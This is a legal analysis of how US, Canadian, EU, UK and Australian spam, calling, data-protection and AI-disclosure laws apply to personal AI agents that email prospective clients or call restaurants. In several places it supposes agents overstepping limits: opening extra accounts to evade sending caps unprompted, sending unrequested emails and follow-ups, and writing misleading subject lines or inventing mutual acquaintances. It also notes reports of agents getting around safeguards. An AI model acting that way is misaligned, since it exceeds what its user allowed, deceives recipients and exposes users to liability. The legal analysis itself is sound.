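The header, including the "from" line, must not be materially false or misleading. A "from" line satisfies this rule if it accurately identifies any person who initiated the message, and the agent writes from the designer's own account. CAN-SPAM doesn't require disclosure that software wrote the email.

An agent might instead sign as an invented assistant, "Emma". In *Silverstein v. Keynetics, Inc*, a short unpublished ruling from 2018, the Ninth Circuit held that fictitious sender names weren't materially misleading. The names didn't imitate anyone the recipient knew, the domain was accurate, and the subject lines were obviously commercial. The ruling would be less helpful for an email from "Emma" with the subject line "Quick question", which isn't obviously commercial.

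The subject line must not be likely to mislead a reasonable recipient about a material fact in the message. An agent might write "Following up on our conversation", a common opening in sales email, when there was no conversation. The designer breaks the rule only if the designer knew the subject line was likely to mislead, or if that knowledge is "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". A designer who never saw the subject lines has a real defense, but the defense is weaker if the designer read an agent log that displayed them. The FTC or a state can get a court order to stop the emails without proving knowledge.

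The email must also be clearly identified as an advertisement or solicitation. Congress barred the FTC from requiring specific wording for this, so "I'm a freelance designer looking for new clients" is probably enough.

The email also needs a valid postal address for the sender. An agent told only to "find me clients" may well leave it out, as most people do in ordinary email. It could also give the designer's home address to 200 strangers, which would comply with CAN-SPAM but might upset the designer. The FTC's rules allow a post office box instead.

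The email must clearly tell the recipient how to opt out, and that method must work for at least 30 days after the email is sent. The designer's inbox can receive a refusal, but that isn't enough unless the email says that the recipient can opt out by replying. A sentence such as "Reply 'no' and I won't write again" would do.

Once a recipient opts out, the sender has 10 business days to stop. Anyone else acting for the sender violates this rule only if they know about the opt-out or the circumstances fairly imply that they do. The sender can violate it without knowing, so if the agent receives "no thanks" and writes again a month later, the designer has broken the rule even if they saw neither email.

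A designer who switches to another company's agent must also keep honoring earlier opt-outs, because the designer is still the same sender. The new agent starts with an empty opt-out list. Congress prohibited passing on the address of someone who has opted out, but it made an exception for transfers made to comply with the law, so the designer can move the old list to the new agent.

Without special instructions, the introduction emails probably lack a postal address and an opt-out notice, and some may have misleading subject lines. A developer could add the address and notice in a standard footer, provided the software can identify which emails are commercial.

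### Harvested addresses and automatic accounts

Congress noted in 2003 that bulk mailers used programs to collect addresses from websites, and it made emailing addresses collected this way an "aggravated" violation only if three conditions are met. The email must already be unlawful for another reason, such as a missing opt-out notice. The website must have carried a notice that its operator won't give or sell addresses to others for sending email. The person who initiated the email must also have known how the agent got the address, or the circumstances must fairly imply that they knew.

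John Levine, who writes about email policy, has such a notice at the foot of his blog, and it closely follows the statute's wording. Older harvesting programs could pick out anything with an @ sign and discard the rest of the page. A language model usually processes the surrounding text as well, so the agent's log may show that the notice was in its input when it took the address. It is much less clear that this amounts to knowledge on the designer's part.

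Guessing addresses can also be an aggravated violation. If an agent can't find an address for Dana Reyes, who works at a bakery, it may try "dana", "dreyes" and "dana.reyes" at the bakery's domain. The statute covers automated tools that combine names, letters or numbers "into numerous permutations". Three guesses may not be numerous for one person, but they could be if the agent repeats the process for 200 people.

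A sender also commits an aggravated violation by using automated means to register multiple email or social media accounts for sending unlawful commercial email. Wallace had over 11,000 MySpace accounts, but MySpace failed to establish this violation at an early stage of the case because it hadn't shown that only bots could have opened them. An agent could plausibly open extra accounts to get around a daily sending limit, even if the user never suggested it, and its log might supply the proof of automation that MySpace lacked.

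### Direct messages on social networks

Trial courts have held that messages inside a social network are email under CAN-SPAM, which defines an email address as a destination "commonly expressed" as a user name and a domain. In the Wallace case, the judge reasoned that a destination can also be expressed in other ways, and applied the law to messages between MySpace members. Hogan Lovells' *CAN-SPAM Held to Apply to Social Media Messaging* describes a 2011 ruling that extended this reasoning to posts on users' walls and news feeds, in Facebook's case against the marketing company MaxBounty.

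This reading is broad. If any destination counts as an email address, then a phone number does too and every text is an email, even though Congress regulated texts separately under the TCPA. The argument is much stronger for private messages than for wall posts, because a private message goes to one user's unique account. An agent that sends the designer's pitch through LinkedIn should therefore include the same footer, even if a postal address looks odd in a chat window.

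*Facebook, Inc. v. Vachani* (2016), a Ninth Circuit case about the company Power Ventures, is closer to the situation of a personal agent. Power's software used its users' Facebook accounts to send messages promoting the company's website, and some of the emails named Facebook as the sender. According to Mintz's *Facebook v. Vachani* (2016), the court found this acceptable because Power, its users and Facebook had all "initiated" the messages, and naming one of them was enough. Wallace, by contrast, had tricked people into revealing their passwords, and access by fraud makes even an accurate header misleading. An agent with its user's real permission is much more like Power.

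### Who can sue, and for how much

An ordinary recipient of an unlawful email cannot sue under CAN-SPAM. The FTC enforces it in most cases, other federal agencies cover certain industries such as banking, and state attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents. A "provider of Internet access service" that the emails have adversely affected can also sue. An email host can qualify as a provider, and the Internet Library of Law and Court Decisions describes a 2007 ruling that MySpace qualified too.

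The FTC puts the maximum penalty at $53,088 per email, or about $10.6 million for the designer's 200, though no sensible regulator would seek that much. A state can claim up to $250 per email, or $50,000 if all 200 recipients live there, and a court can triple the amount for willful and knowing violations or for aggravated ones such as harvesting addresses. To get damages, the state must prove that the defendant knew of the act or omission, or that the circumstances fairly implied this. An email host can claim up to $25 for most violations and up to $100 for a false header. For missing footers, states and hosts must also show a "pattern or practice", which 200 identical omissions probably are.

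In practice, the designer is unlikely to face action from any of them. Two hundred emails hardly burden a large email host, and the FTC has bigger targets, possibly including a developer whose product sends millions of emails without footers. Whether that developer counts as an initiator is a separate question. Good defaults would help a developer sued by a state or a host, since a court may reduce damages if the defendant carefully maintained reasonable procedures to prevent violations.

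Under the TCPA, a restaurant can claim $500 for one call to a mobile phone, even if the call was welcome, while someone who gets an unwanted sales email with no opt-out can claim nothing under federal law.

### What state law adds

One reason for a national law was that an email address doesn't reveal where its owner lives, so even an honest sender can't tell which state's rules apply. CAN-SPAM therefore overrides state laws that expressly regulate commercial email, except to the extent that they prohibit "falsity or deception". California's opt-in law for commercial email was due to start on 1 January 2004, but CAN-SPAM took effect that day and displaced it.

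Washington's 1998 Commercial Electronic Mail Act is an example of a state law that can survive federal preemption. According to the National Law Review's summary, it covers email that promotes real property, goods or services for sale or lease. This wording fits the used keyboard better than the federal term "commercial product" does. The act also prohibits false or misleading information in a subject line, and recipients can sue for a fixed sum without proving loss.

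In *Brown v. Old Navy, LLC* (2025), customers complained about subject lines that, for example, falsely suggested a sale was about to end. The Washington Supreme Court held that the act prohibits any false or misleading information in a subject line, not only subject lines that disguise an advertisement as something else. According to Cooley's *Washington's CEMA Amendments Take Effect June 11* (2026), plaintiffs filed more than 100 suits in the following year, after eight in the previous two decades. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, who are defending over a dozen of the suits, write in *CEMA-ingly Endless Litigation* (2026) that they know of no plaintiff who claims to have read the emails, though the statute allows claims by people who haven't. They also report copycat suits in Maryland, Indiana and Florida.

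The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2274* (2026) then cut the law's damages from $500 to $100 per email, or actual damages if those are higher, and added a knowledge requirement in nearly the same words as CAN-SPAM's. Both changes apply to every suit filed since 11 June 2026, even if the emails were sent earlier.

A recipient in Washington who gets an email from the designer's agent with the subject line "Following up on our conversation" could therefore claim $100, if the designer knew about the subject line or the circumstances fairly imply that the designer knew. The designer must also have had reason to know that the recipient lived in Washington, unless the email came from a computer in the state. Read literally, that exception would cover an agent running on a rented server in Washington, wherever the designer lives.

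Retailers argue that CAN-SPAM overrides Washington's subject-line rule. Morgan Lewis' *Emerging Digital Marketing Risks* (2026) cites decisions by federal appeals courts, including the Ninth Circuit, that confined CAN-SPAM's exception for state laws against "falsity or deception" to claims resembling traditional fraud. The argument has failed so far. Faegre Drinker's *Federal Court Upholds Washington State Commercial Electronic Mail Act* reports that Judge James Robart rejected it in a suit against Nike. He found that the exception doesn't mention fraud or tort law, and he distinguished the main Ninth Circuit precedent because it concerned headers.

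Robart's reading fits the text better, and the new knowledge requirement brings Washington's rule closer to fraud anyway. But the question is still unsettled. In May 2026 the retailers' group RILA filed a brief, *Shahpur v. Ulta Salon, Cosmetics & Fragrance, Inc* (2026), urging a trial court to allow an immediate appeal on it. Law360's *Home Depot, Keurig Spam Suits Paused For 9th Circ. Ruling* reported that in the autumn another federal judge paused suits against Home Depot and Bed Bath & Beyond to await a Ninth Circuit ruling in a related appeal.

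### Laws on disclosing a bot

Some states require people to disclose when a machine is communicating for them. These laws aren't specific to email, so CAN-SPAM doesn't preempt them, but they rarely apply to a personal agent.

California's bot law took effect in July 2019. As passed, it prohibits using a bot online to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, but only if the aim is to deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A user who tells an agent to sound human may intend to hide that it is artificial without intending to deceive anyone about the content of its messages. The law also defines a bot as an account whose actions are all, or substantially all, not the result of a person. The user presumably still types some emails, so the account may not qualify. The law defines "online" as public-facing websites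 and apps, so it is doubtful that it covers private email.

Utah and Maine focus on consumer transactions. Utah's 2024 law, as amended in 2025, generally requires a business that uses generative AI in such a transaction to disclose it when the consumer clearly asks. Maine's 2025 law prohibits using a chatbot or similar technology in trade with a consumer in a way that could make a reasonable person believe they are dealing with a human, unless the consumer gets clear notice. It applies even if the consumer doesn't ask, and it requires no intent to deceive. Maine's law probably wouldn't apply if the designer's agent wrote to bakeries there, because a bakery buying a logo isn't a consumer. It could well apply if the agent wrote to engaged couples there, in the designer's name, to offer wedding invitations.

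## Consent rules in Canada, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia

Canada, the EU, the UK and Australia generally require consent before the first email, whereas US law only lets someone who gets the designer's email refuse further ones. All four relax this requirement somewhat for messages to businesses, and the legality of most of the introduction emails depends on how far they relax it. The restaurant calls carry less legal risk in these jurisdictions than under the TCPA, because none of the four bans such calls merely for using a synthetic voice.

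### Canada

Canada's anti-spam law (CASL) has applied to messages since July 2014. Its official text, Department of Justice Canada's *An Act to promote the efficiency and adaptability of the Canadian economy* (2010), makes it unlawful to "send or cause or permit to be sent" a commercial electronic message unless the recipient has consented and the message contains certain information. The law covers email, texts, instant messages and some voice messages.

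Under Canadian law, a message is commercial if encouraging a commercial activity is "one of its purposes", judging by its content, links and contact details. The test under CAN-SPAM is the message's primary purpose, so a personal email with a sales pitch in the last line could fall outside the US law and still break the Canadian one. A single transaction can be a commercial activity even if nobody expects a profit, and the Act gives an offer to sell goods as an example. An agent that emails strangers in Canada to sell the used keyboard, which was a hard case under US law, is therefore sending commercial messages. A request for consent also counts as a commercial message, so the agent can't avoid the problem by first emailing to ask permission.

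Consent can be express or implied. To get express consent, the sender must say clearly what the consent is for and who is asking. The Act limits implied consent to a few situations, such as a purchase from the sender in the past two years or an inquiry in the past six months. The situation that matters for the designer is when the recipient has "conspicuously published" the address without a statement refusing unsolicited commercial messages, and the message is relevant to the recipient's business or official role.

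Many of the emails may meet the consent rules because the designer's agent took all 200 addresses from websites. A bakery that lists a general address for business inquiries probably has to accept an offer to redesign its menus. A pastry chef whose own address appears under a recipe has stronger grounds to object, because design work has little to do with the chef's job.

The designer would have to prove all of this, since the Act puts the burden of proof on whoever claims to have consent. Blackstone Learning, a training company, sent about 380,000 emails to government employees in 2014 and argued that their addresses were all public. According to Mondaq, it offered very little support for this and none for the other two conditions. An agent could easily keep better evidence by saving, for each address, the page it came from, the date and the reason the offer seemed relevant.

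Even with consent, the email must identify the sender, give contact details and include a way to unsubscribe that works for at least 60 days. The sender must act on an unsubscribe request within 10 business days. If an agent sends 200 emails without these elements, each one breaks the law, even if the addresses were public.

CASL doesn't apply to a message sent "by or on behalf of" one individual to another with whom they have a personal or family relationship, so a user keeps this exemption when an agent writes the message. Department of Justice Canada's *Electronic Commerce Protection Regulations* (2013) require the two people to have had "direct, voluntary, two-way communications", and list shared interests and how often they are in touch among the relevant factors. Accepting someone as a friend on social media generally isn't enough, according to Canadian Electrical Wholesaler's *5 Types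 of Consent*. A long exchange between a stranger and the user's agent probably isn't enough either, because the two humans have never communicated directly.

The regulations also allow one message without consent after a referral. If a friend of the designer suggests a client whom the friend also knows, the agent may write to the client once, as long as it gives the friend's full name and mentions the referral. This exception does not apply if the agent invents the mutual acquaintance.

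The restaurant calls might count as commercial messages under CASL, because the Act's examples include offers to purchase a service. The Act excludes two-way voice conversations "between individuals" and voice recordings, but an agent isn't an individual and its speech isn't a recording. A separate exemption covers messages to a business that consist solely of an inquiry about what the business does, which surely includes asking a restaurant for a table. The designer's emails don't qualify for this exemption because they promote the designer.

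Canada's telecommunications regulator, the CRTC, has separate rules for equipment that dials stored numbers and delivers a recorded or synthesized voice message. Sales calls made this way require express consent. Other calls do not, but they must begin by identifying the person for whom the call is made. An AI agent likely counts as such equipment, though this is untested. If it does, it should begin by saying whom it is calling for and why.

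CASL also makes it unlawful to "aid, induce, procure or cause to be procured" the sending of a prohibited message. This could apply to a developer whose product writes to strangers without a footer, even if only the designer counts as the sender. In 2018 guidance, the CRTC took the view that a company can break this rule without knowing that its service helped a spammer. The developer has a defense if it exercised due diligence to prevent the violation, and a carrier isn't liable merely because it carried the message.

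The maximum penalty is C$1 million for an individual and C$10 million for anyone else, according to the Department of Justice Canada text. The CRTC must consider ability to pay, and it is no more likely than the FTC to pursue a single designer.

CASL as passed would have let recipients sue for up to C$200 per breach, according to the law firm Blakes, or as much as C$40,000 for the designer's 200 emails. The government suspended this right in June 2017, a month before it was due to start. Business groups had complained that the Act was too ambiguous to expose them to lawsuits before Parliament had reviewed it, according to Canada Gazette's *Order in Council Repealing the Coming into Force of the Private Right* (2017). Supporters of the right answered that Parliament had intended it to start on that date.

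The right to sue under CASL, Canada's anti-spam law, no longer exists, although many accounts still describe it as suspended. Canada automatically repeals provisions that have gone too long without coming into force. Department of Justice Canada's *2025 Annual Report, Statutes Repeal Act* (2025) listed the sections creating this right for repeal on 31 December 2025, and the current text of CASL marks them as repealed. A Canadian who gets an unlawful email from an agent can still complain to the regulator.

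### The ePrivacy Directive

The EU's rule on unwanted messages is in the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, which each member state must turn into national law. *Article 13 Unsolicited communications* requires prior consent for direct marketing by email or by "automated calling and communication systems without human intervention". The directive defines email broadly enough to include texts and voicemail. A business that got a customer's address while selling something may use it to advertise similar products without prior consent, but this exception doesn't cover messages to strangers.

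The phrase "without human intervention" makes more sense as a description of the call itself than of the decision to start it. An agent that picks the number, dials and does all the talking fits that description, even though a person asked for the call. If asking for a call counted as intervention, the rule would never apply to anything, because a person also switches on an ordinary robocall machine. It is less clear whether the rule applies if the user approves each call with a tap. In 2017 the European Commission proposed a replacement that would have avoided this difficulty. The draft text in FEDMA (2017), a position paper from a marketing trade association, covered automated systems "with or without human interaction". The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so the old wording remains.

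The questions of intervention and consent arise only if the message is direct marketing, which the directive doesn't define. In a 2021 case about advertisements that looked like emails in an inbox, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether the message had a commercial aim and reached a consumer directly and individually. The introduction emails have a commercial aim, but the restaurant calls don't in any ordinary sense, because the caller is the customer.

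In 2008 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that even a company's request to buy something can be advertising. The car dealer that had received the requests by fax still lost, because a business that publishes its number consents to inquiries from customers. On the same day, the court held that a football club hadn't consented to an offer of online advertising merely by putting its email address on its website. Applied to agents, the first ruling allows the restaurant calls and the second prohibits the introduction emails.

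The directive requires prior consent only when the recipient is a natural person, and leaves member states to decide how to protect companies. Germany requires consent for advertising emails to companies too. France lets a business email people at work without consent if the message concerns their job and they can easily refuse. The same 200 emails could therefore be unlawful in Germany but mostly lawful in France.

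German recipients can also take legal action themselves. In 2009 the Federal Court of Justice held that a single unsolicited advertising email can unlawfully interfere with a business, which can then seek a court order against the sender. In practice, the business's lawyer often first sends a letter demanding that the sender promise to stop and pay the lawyer's costs. For a small sender such as a freelance designer, one German business that objects is a greater legal risk than CAN-SPAM.

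### The household exemption

The runaway texts and the unprompted email don't advertise anything, so the spam laws don't cover them. European data protection law might apply, because it doesn't depend on a message's purpose. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the "processing" of personal data, which includes collecting, storing and using it. A stranger's email address is personal data if it relates to an identifiable person, even when it is a work address on a public website. So is a chef's mobile number, though a restaurant's general phone number usually isn't.

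The GDPR exempts a person who processes data "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Two rulings of the Court of Justice mainly determine how much of an agent's work this exemption covers.

In *Lindqvist* (2003), a volunteer in a Swedish parish published web pages that gave her colleagues' names and some of their phone numbers. The court held that the exemption covers only private and family life, which doesn't include publishing people's details to anyone on the internet. In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech man put a camera on his house after repeated attacks on his family. The court refused him the exemption because the camera also filmed the street and the house opposite, which were outside his private sphere. But it accepted that writing letters and keeping an address book are personal activities, even though they involve information about others.

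The exemption should apply to booking a table, which is close to writing a letter. The agent finds a number, uses it once for the user's dinner, and publishes nothing. The unprompted email is probably exempt too, at least for the user, because it is one piece of correspondence about private affairs. The designer can't use the exemption, because looking for clients is professional.

The outcome is less clear when a private user has an agent research strangers on a large scale. Suppose someone tells an agent to find 300 local people who might support a campaign against a new road, and it reads their public profiles and writes to each. The campaign is unpaid and non-commercial, but a court would probably still refuse the exemption, as the Court of Justice did in 2018 for Jehovah's Witnesses who kept notes on people they visited. The court stressed that door-to-door preaching goes beyond the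 preachers' private sphere. *Ryneš* protects the address book that a person builds up over years of knowing people, and it would be a stretch to extend that protection to a list of strangers that software compiles overnight.

Without the exemption, the designer needs a legal ground for using each address. Under the GDPR, direct marketing can be a "legitimate interest", which may be enough for business contacts but can't replace the consent that national spam law requires. The designer must also tell people where their data came from, no later than the first message, and stop if they object. Very few cold emails explain how the sender found the address, though an agent could easily add a sentence about it.

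### Controller or processor

Most GDPR duties fall on the controller, who determines the "purposes and means" of processing. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf and has fewer duties, mainly to follow instructions and keep the data secure. The designer decided to look for clients and is therefore a controller. A developer that runs the agent on its own servers would prefer to be classed as the designer's processor, and it probably is one in the simplest version of the introduction emails.

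One weakness in this position is that the designer decided very little. European regulators treat the choice of whose data to process as a controller's decision, and here the agent made it. The developer can answer that the agent was carrying out the designer's instruction, as a mailing house does when it picks names that match a client's description. That seems right for "find me clients" but is much less convincing for the unprompted email. The user had no purpose for the agent to carry out in that case, while the developer had chosen to make the agent run on a schedule and look for things to do.

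A developer that uses recipients' replies to train its models is a controller for that training, because it trains them for its own purposes. It might also share responsibility for the outreach. In the Jehovah's Witnesses case, the court held that the religious community was a joint controller because it had organized and encouraged the preaching, even though it had never seen its members' notes. A developer that advertises its agent's ability to find strangers to write to also encourages outreach to some degree, although it has less stake in each message than the community had in the preaching.

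A private user's exemption doesn't pass to the developer. The GDPR's preamble states that the regulation still applies to controllers or processors that provide the means for other people's household activities. But if the developer is only a processor, it can reply that it isn't the one who has to explain or justify the processing. Since the user is exempt, nobody then has to tell the recipient where the agent found their address. This is a good reason for treating the developer as a controller when the user is a private person, though no court has yet ruled on it.

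All of this assumes that the developer handles the data. If the user runs OpenClaw on their own computer with a local model, the project's contributors don't receive any data and are probably neither controllers nor processors, because publishing software doesn't count as processing data.

Regulators are only starting to work through these questions. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026) reports that the regulator recently discussed agents with global technology companies for which it is the lead EU authority.

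### The United Kingdom

The UK kept both sets of EU rules after leaving. Its version of Article 13 is in the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations 2003 (PECR), which forbid a person to "transmit" or "instigate the transmission of" an unsolicited marketing email without the recipient's consent. The ban protects "individual subscribers", which include sole traders and some partnerships but not companies. A marketing email to a company must still show who sent it and give an address for opting out.

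The designer's agent would therefore have to know whether a bakery is a limited company or a sole trader. The website may not make this clear, but the agent could check the public register of companies before sending. Without this check, some of the 200 emails will almost certainly be unlawful.

PECR requires consent for marketing calls if an automated system calls several numbers and plays "recorded matter". The regulations describe such a system as one that can transmit sounds "which are not live speech". An agent's voice isn't live speech, though a developer could argue that it isn't a recording either. The rule doesn't apply to the restaurant calls because they aren't marketing.

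The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 raised the maximum fine for unlawful marketing from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, the same as under UK data protection law. The increase makes little difference to the designer, because a £500,000 fine would already have been ruinous. It matters for a company with millions of users if the regulator can show that the company instigated their messages. Under PECR, anyone who suffers damage from a violation can also claim compensation, but a person who has merely deleted an email will struggle to show damage.

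The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), stated in a January 2026 report that organizations remain responsible for agents they "develop, deploy or integrate", and listed the division between controllers and processors among the new risks. In October it contacted several developers after reports of agents getting around safeguards. It also held a call for evidence that ran until 20 November (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*). Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

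The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a November report on online advertising, also concluded that agents create no new set of data protection requirements in that field and that an organization can't hand its responsibility to an agent.

These statements concern organizations. Heaton, a consultant writing for businesses, concludes that responsibility lies mostly with the business that uses the agent, not the company that built it. That is reasonable advice for a firm with staff, but it can't apply to a private user covered by the household exemption. ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) is more relevant to recipients. Before the launch, the ICO told Meta that both users and "the wider public", which includes people who get messages from Muse, must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. The statement doesn't explain how people without an account could control this,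 and Meta has so far agreed only to a voluntary monitoring scheme.

### Australia

Australia's Spam Act 2003 bans sending "a commercial electronic message" with a link to Australia unless the recipient has consented, so a single email can break the law. As in Canada, a sender can infer consent from a published work address if the message is relevant to the recipient's job and no notice refuses such messages. The legality of the designer's emails would therefore depend on much the same facts as in Canada, and they too need accurate sender details and a way to unsubscribe. The Act also restricts software designed or marketed for harvesting addresses. A general-purpose agent probably doesn't fit that description, but an add-on called something like "lead finder" might. Voice calls fall under a separate telemarketing law, which doesn't cover a customer's call to book a table.

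### The duty to disclose an AI

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people, such as an agent that calls a restaurant, so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU's 2026 amendments didn't change that date, though they delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems and gave existing products more time to meet a separate duty to mark synthetic content.

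The provider is whoever develops the system and puts it on the market under their own name, which for a personal agent means the developer. The Act exempts much open-source software, but not from Article 50, so a project like OpenClaw can't rely on its license to avoid that article.

The restaurant calls are an easy case because the agent talks to a person who may not recognize a good synthetic voice as AI. The developer must therefore design the agent to disclose that it is an AI by the start of the call. The introduction emails are harder, because someone who reads one email may not be "interacting" with the system that wrote it, though they clearly are once they reply and the agent answers. A developer could also argue that its product is intended to interact with the user, and that everyone else is corresponding with the user through it. This reading would exclude the people who most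 need the disclosure, since the user already knows the agent is an AI.

A private user has no duty under Article 50(1), and the Act's duties for "deployers", the people and organizations that use AI systems, don't apply to purely personal use. A user who tells the agent to sound human therefore doesn't break the Act, but the developer might if its software lets that instruction switch off the disclosure. The designer is a deployer but must disclose only in special cases, such as when the agent makes sales calls in a clone of the designer's own voice.

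The exemption for personal use mentions only deployers, so it may not cover hobbyists who build agents for their own use, because they could count as providers. Lawmakers probably did not intend to fine people for home-made software, and regulators are unlikely to try.

### The two cases in each place

The table assumes that the user and the recipients live in the same place.

| Law | Introduction emails | Restaurant calls |
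|---|---|---|
| Canada: CASL and CRTC calling rules | Lawful only for published addresses without a refusal notice, if design work is relevant to the recipient's role and the email has the required footer | Lawful without consent, but the agent should first say whom it is calling for |
| EU: ePrivacy Directive | Unlawful without consent if the recipient is an individual, subject to national rules on business contacts; Germany also requires consent for companies | Not direct marketing, so no consent needed |
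| EU and UK: data protection law | The designer needs a legal ground, must explain where the address came from and must respect objections | The user is probably exempt; a developer that hosts the agent isn't |
| EU: AI Act, Article 50(1) | The developer should build in a disclosure, at least for replies; the designer has no duty | The developer must build in a disclosure; the user has no duty |
| UK: PECR | Unlawful without consent for sole traders and some partnerships; lawful for companies if the email identifies the sender and gives an address for refusals | Not direct marketing, so no consent needed |
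| Australia: Spam Act | Much as in Canada | Outside the Act |

An agent told to "find me clients" may message people in other countries. CASL applies if someone uses a computer in Canada to send or open the message, so a designer in Ohio can break it by emailing someone in Canada. The GDPR also covers businesses outside the EU that offer services to people in the EU. Canada lets senders in Canada follow the anti-spam law of certain other countries, including the United States, when writing to people there.

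An agent can usually tell which country's rules apply because it has just read the bakery's website, which probably gives a street and a city. A developer could have the agent note the country and hold back any email that needs consent there. The designer would lose the chance to email some German bakeries, but very little else.

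## Who counts as the sender

Laws on robocalls and spam penalize the person who made the call or sent the message. That person is easy to identify when a human dials or types, but harder to identify when a personal AI agent sends the message, because the user may only have stated a goal and the developer may never have heard of the recipient. The TCPA applies to a person who "makes" or "initiates" a call, and CAN-SPAM mostly to a person who "initiates" an email. Anyone who fits these words is an initiator, and a message can have more than one.

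### The FCC's test for calls and texts

The FCC (2013) decided that a person initiates a call by taking "the steps necessary to physically place" it. A company that merely hires the caller usually doesn't do this, but it can become an initiator by giving "specific and comprehensive instructions as to timing and the manner of the call". The dispute involved DISH Network, a satellite television company that sold its service through outside retailers. Several states argued that DISH had initiated the retailers' unlawful sales calls, because nobody would have made them if DISH hadn't paid for the sales. The FCC found this too broad, since it would cover people with only a remote connection to a call.

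Two years later, the FCC (2015) applied this definition to phone apps that text people for their users. The FCC now asks who took the physical steps to place the call, and whether anyone else was so involved in the call that they should also count as an initiator. The answer depends on all the circumstances and on the purposes of the TCPA. The FCC used this test to classify three apps.

YouMail, a voicemail service, let users turn on automatic text replies to people who left them a message. Users decided which kinds of callers would get a reply and whether to add a note. YouMail included a link to opt-out instructions in each text. The FCC held that YouMail was not the maker of these texts, because it "does not control the recipients, timing, or content" to any real extent.

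TextMe, a free texting service, let users invite their friends. A user had to tap "invite your friends", choose some or all of their contacts, and tap again to send. TextMe wrote the invitation and sent it from its own system. The FCC called the company's control of the wording a reason for concern, but still held that the user was the maker of the message, because the user's choices "effectively program the cloud-based dialer".

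A man suing Glide, a video messaging app, alleged that until late July 2013 it texted an invitation to every contact in a user's phone unless the user opted out. Glide replied that its users decided whom to invite and when. The FCC ruled against Glide without settling the facts. It said that if Glide had done what the man described, Glide was the maker of the texts, because the user had no discernible part in deciding whether to send them, to whom, or what they said.

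The TextMe ruling helps developers of AI agents because it means a company can send a message from its own servers without being the one who "physically" placed it. Another part of the 2015 order is less helpful. Global Tel*Link (GTL) connects collect calls from prisoners, and its recorded voice first asks whether the other person will pay. The FCC held that the prisoner makes this call. But if GTL had no way to bill the number, it ended the call and then rang the number up to three more times over three days to offer a prepaid account. The FCC treated these follow-up calls as GTL's own and said those to mobiles needed consent, though it then created a narrow exemption for them. Similarly, a user who asks for one call might not count as having made the further calls their agent places.

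The test for who makes a call has survived so far, but trial judges are less bound by it and it applies to fewer messages. In 2018 a federal appeals court struck down the order's broad definition of an autodialer but left this test in place. Since the *McLaughlin* decision in 2025, trial judges have been free to disagree with the test. YouMail, TextMe and Glide all texted numbers they already had, so after *Facebook v. Duguid* probably none of them would count as using an autodialer, and a court would not need to decide who made the texts. The test now matters mainly for calls that use artificial voices and for sales calls to numbers on the do-not-call registry.

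### What the user has to know

In *Cour v. Life360, Inc.* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied the test to an app that shows people where their friends and family are. Terry Cour, who had never used the app, got a text that read "TJ, check this out!" with a link. When he asked who it was, an automatic reply told him to answer yes, no or help. By his account, the app asked new users for access to their contacts, ticked some of them as "recommended", and offered an "Invite" button. It didn't tell users that the invitations would be texts or when they would go out, and Life360 controlled the wording.

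Judge Thelton Henderson dismissed the case because the user, not Life360, had made the call. The user could have unticked every name but pressed the button anyway. He added that a person who decides to invite somebody is to blame for any intrusion, even without knowing what form the invitation will take.

Later that year, in *Warciak v. One*, Judge Matthew Kennelly let a claim proceed against the company behind a social app called After School. According to an extract published by the law firm Severson, the app told new users to pick classmates from their contacts to prove that they were students, then texted invitations to those classmates. After School's users selected the names, as Life360's users did, but nothing on the screen suggested that the app would contact anyone. Kennelly reasoned that users who didn't know the app would send texts couldn't be the initiators.

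Both judges were ruling on the plaintiff's version of events at an early stage, so neither decision is strong authority, but the two are consistent. To count as the sender, a user has to know that a message will go to somebody, but needn't know the channel, the wording or the exact time. Someone who tells an agent to "find me clients" must expect it to contact people, while someone who asks it to tidy up a calendar may not expect it to email a stranger to move a meeting.

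In *Perkins v. LinkedIn* (2014), members sued the professional networking site over reminder emails it sent in their names. LinkedIn had offered to import members' email contacts and invite them to connect. If a contact didn't respond, it sent a reminder, and later a second one. Judge Lucy Koh, of the same California court, found that the members had agreed to the import and the first invitation. But nothing they had seen mentioned the reminders, so she allowed them to pursue a claim that LinkedIn had used their names without permission to promote itself. She accepted that the reminders could harm a member's reputation by making the member seem to be pestering uninterested contacts. LinkedIn later agreed to a $13 million settlement.

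This case is a useful guide to how far a permission extends, although it wasn't about who initiates a message under the TCPA or CAN-SPAM, and the people suing were the apparent senders, not the recipients. Salespeople routinely follow up two or three times when they get no answer, and an agent that has learned from their emails may do the same. A designer who said "introduce me to some bakeries" has a decent argument that the third email to each bakery wasn't part of the request. The argument is much weaker if the designer said "find me clients", which sets no limit on how hard the agent should try.

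### Initiating a commercial email

CAN-SPAM's definitions in the U.S. Code are broader than the FCC's test. People initiate a commercial email if they "originate or transmit" it, or if they "procure" somebody else to do so. They procure it if they intentionally pay or induce "another person to initiate such a message on one's behalf". More than one person can initiate the same email.

The words "another person" give the designer little protection from liability for the introduction emails. Federal law generally uses "person" for individuals and organizations such as companies, not software, so a designer who instructs a program on their own laptop hasn't procured another person to do anything. But if no other person is involved, the designer must have originated the emails, like anyone who uses a mail-merge program. If the developer runs the agent on its own servers, the developer is another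 person. The designer then procures the emails by paying or asking the developer's service to send them, and the developer transmits them.

The designer might reply that they never intended these 200 emails because they saw neither the list nor the wording. A court would probably decide that intending emails of this kind was enough. Otherwise a company could avoid being an initiator by hiring a marketing firm and refusing to look at its work.

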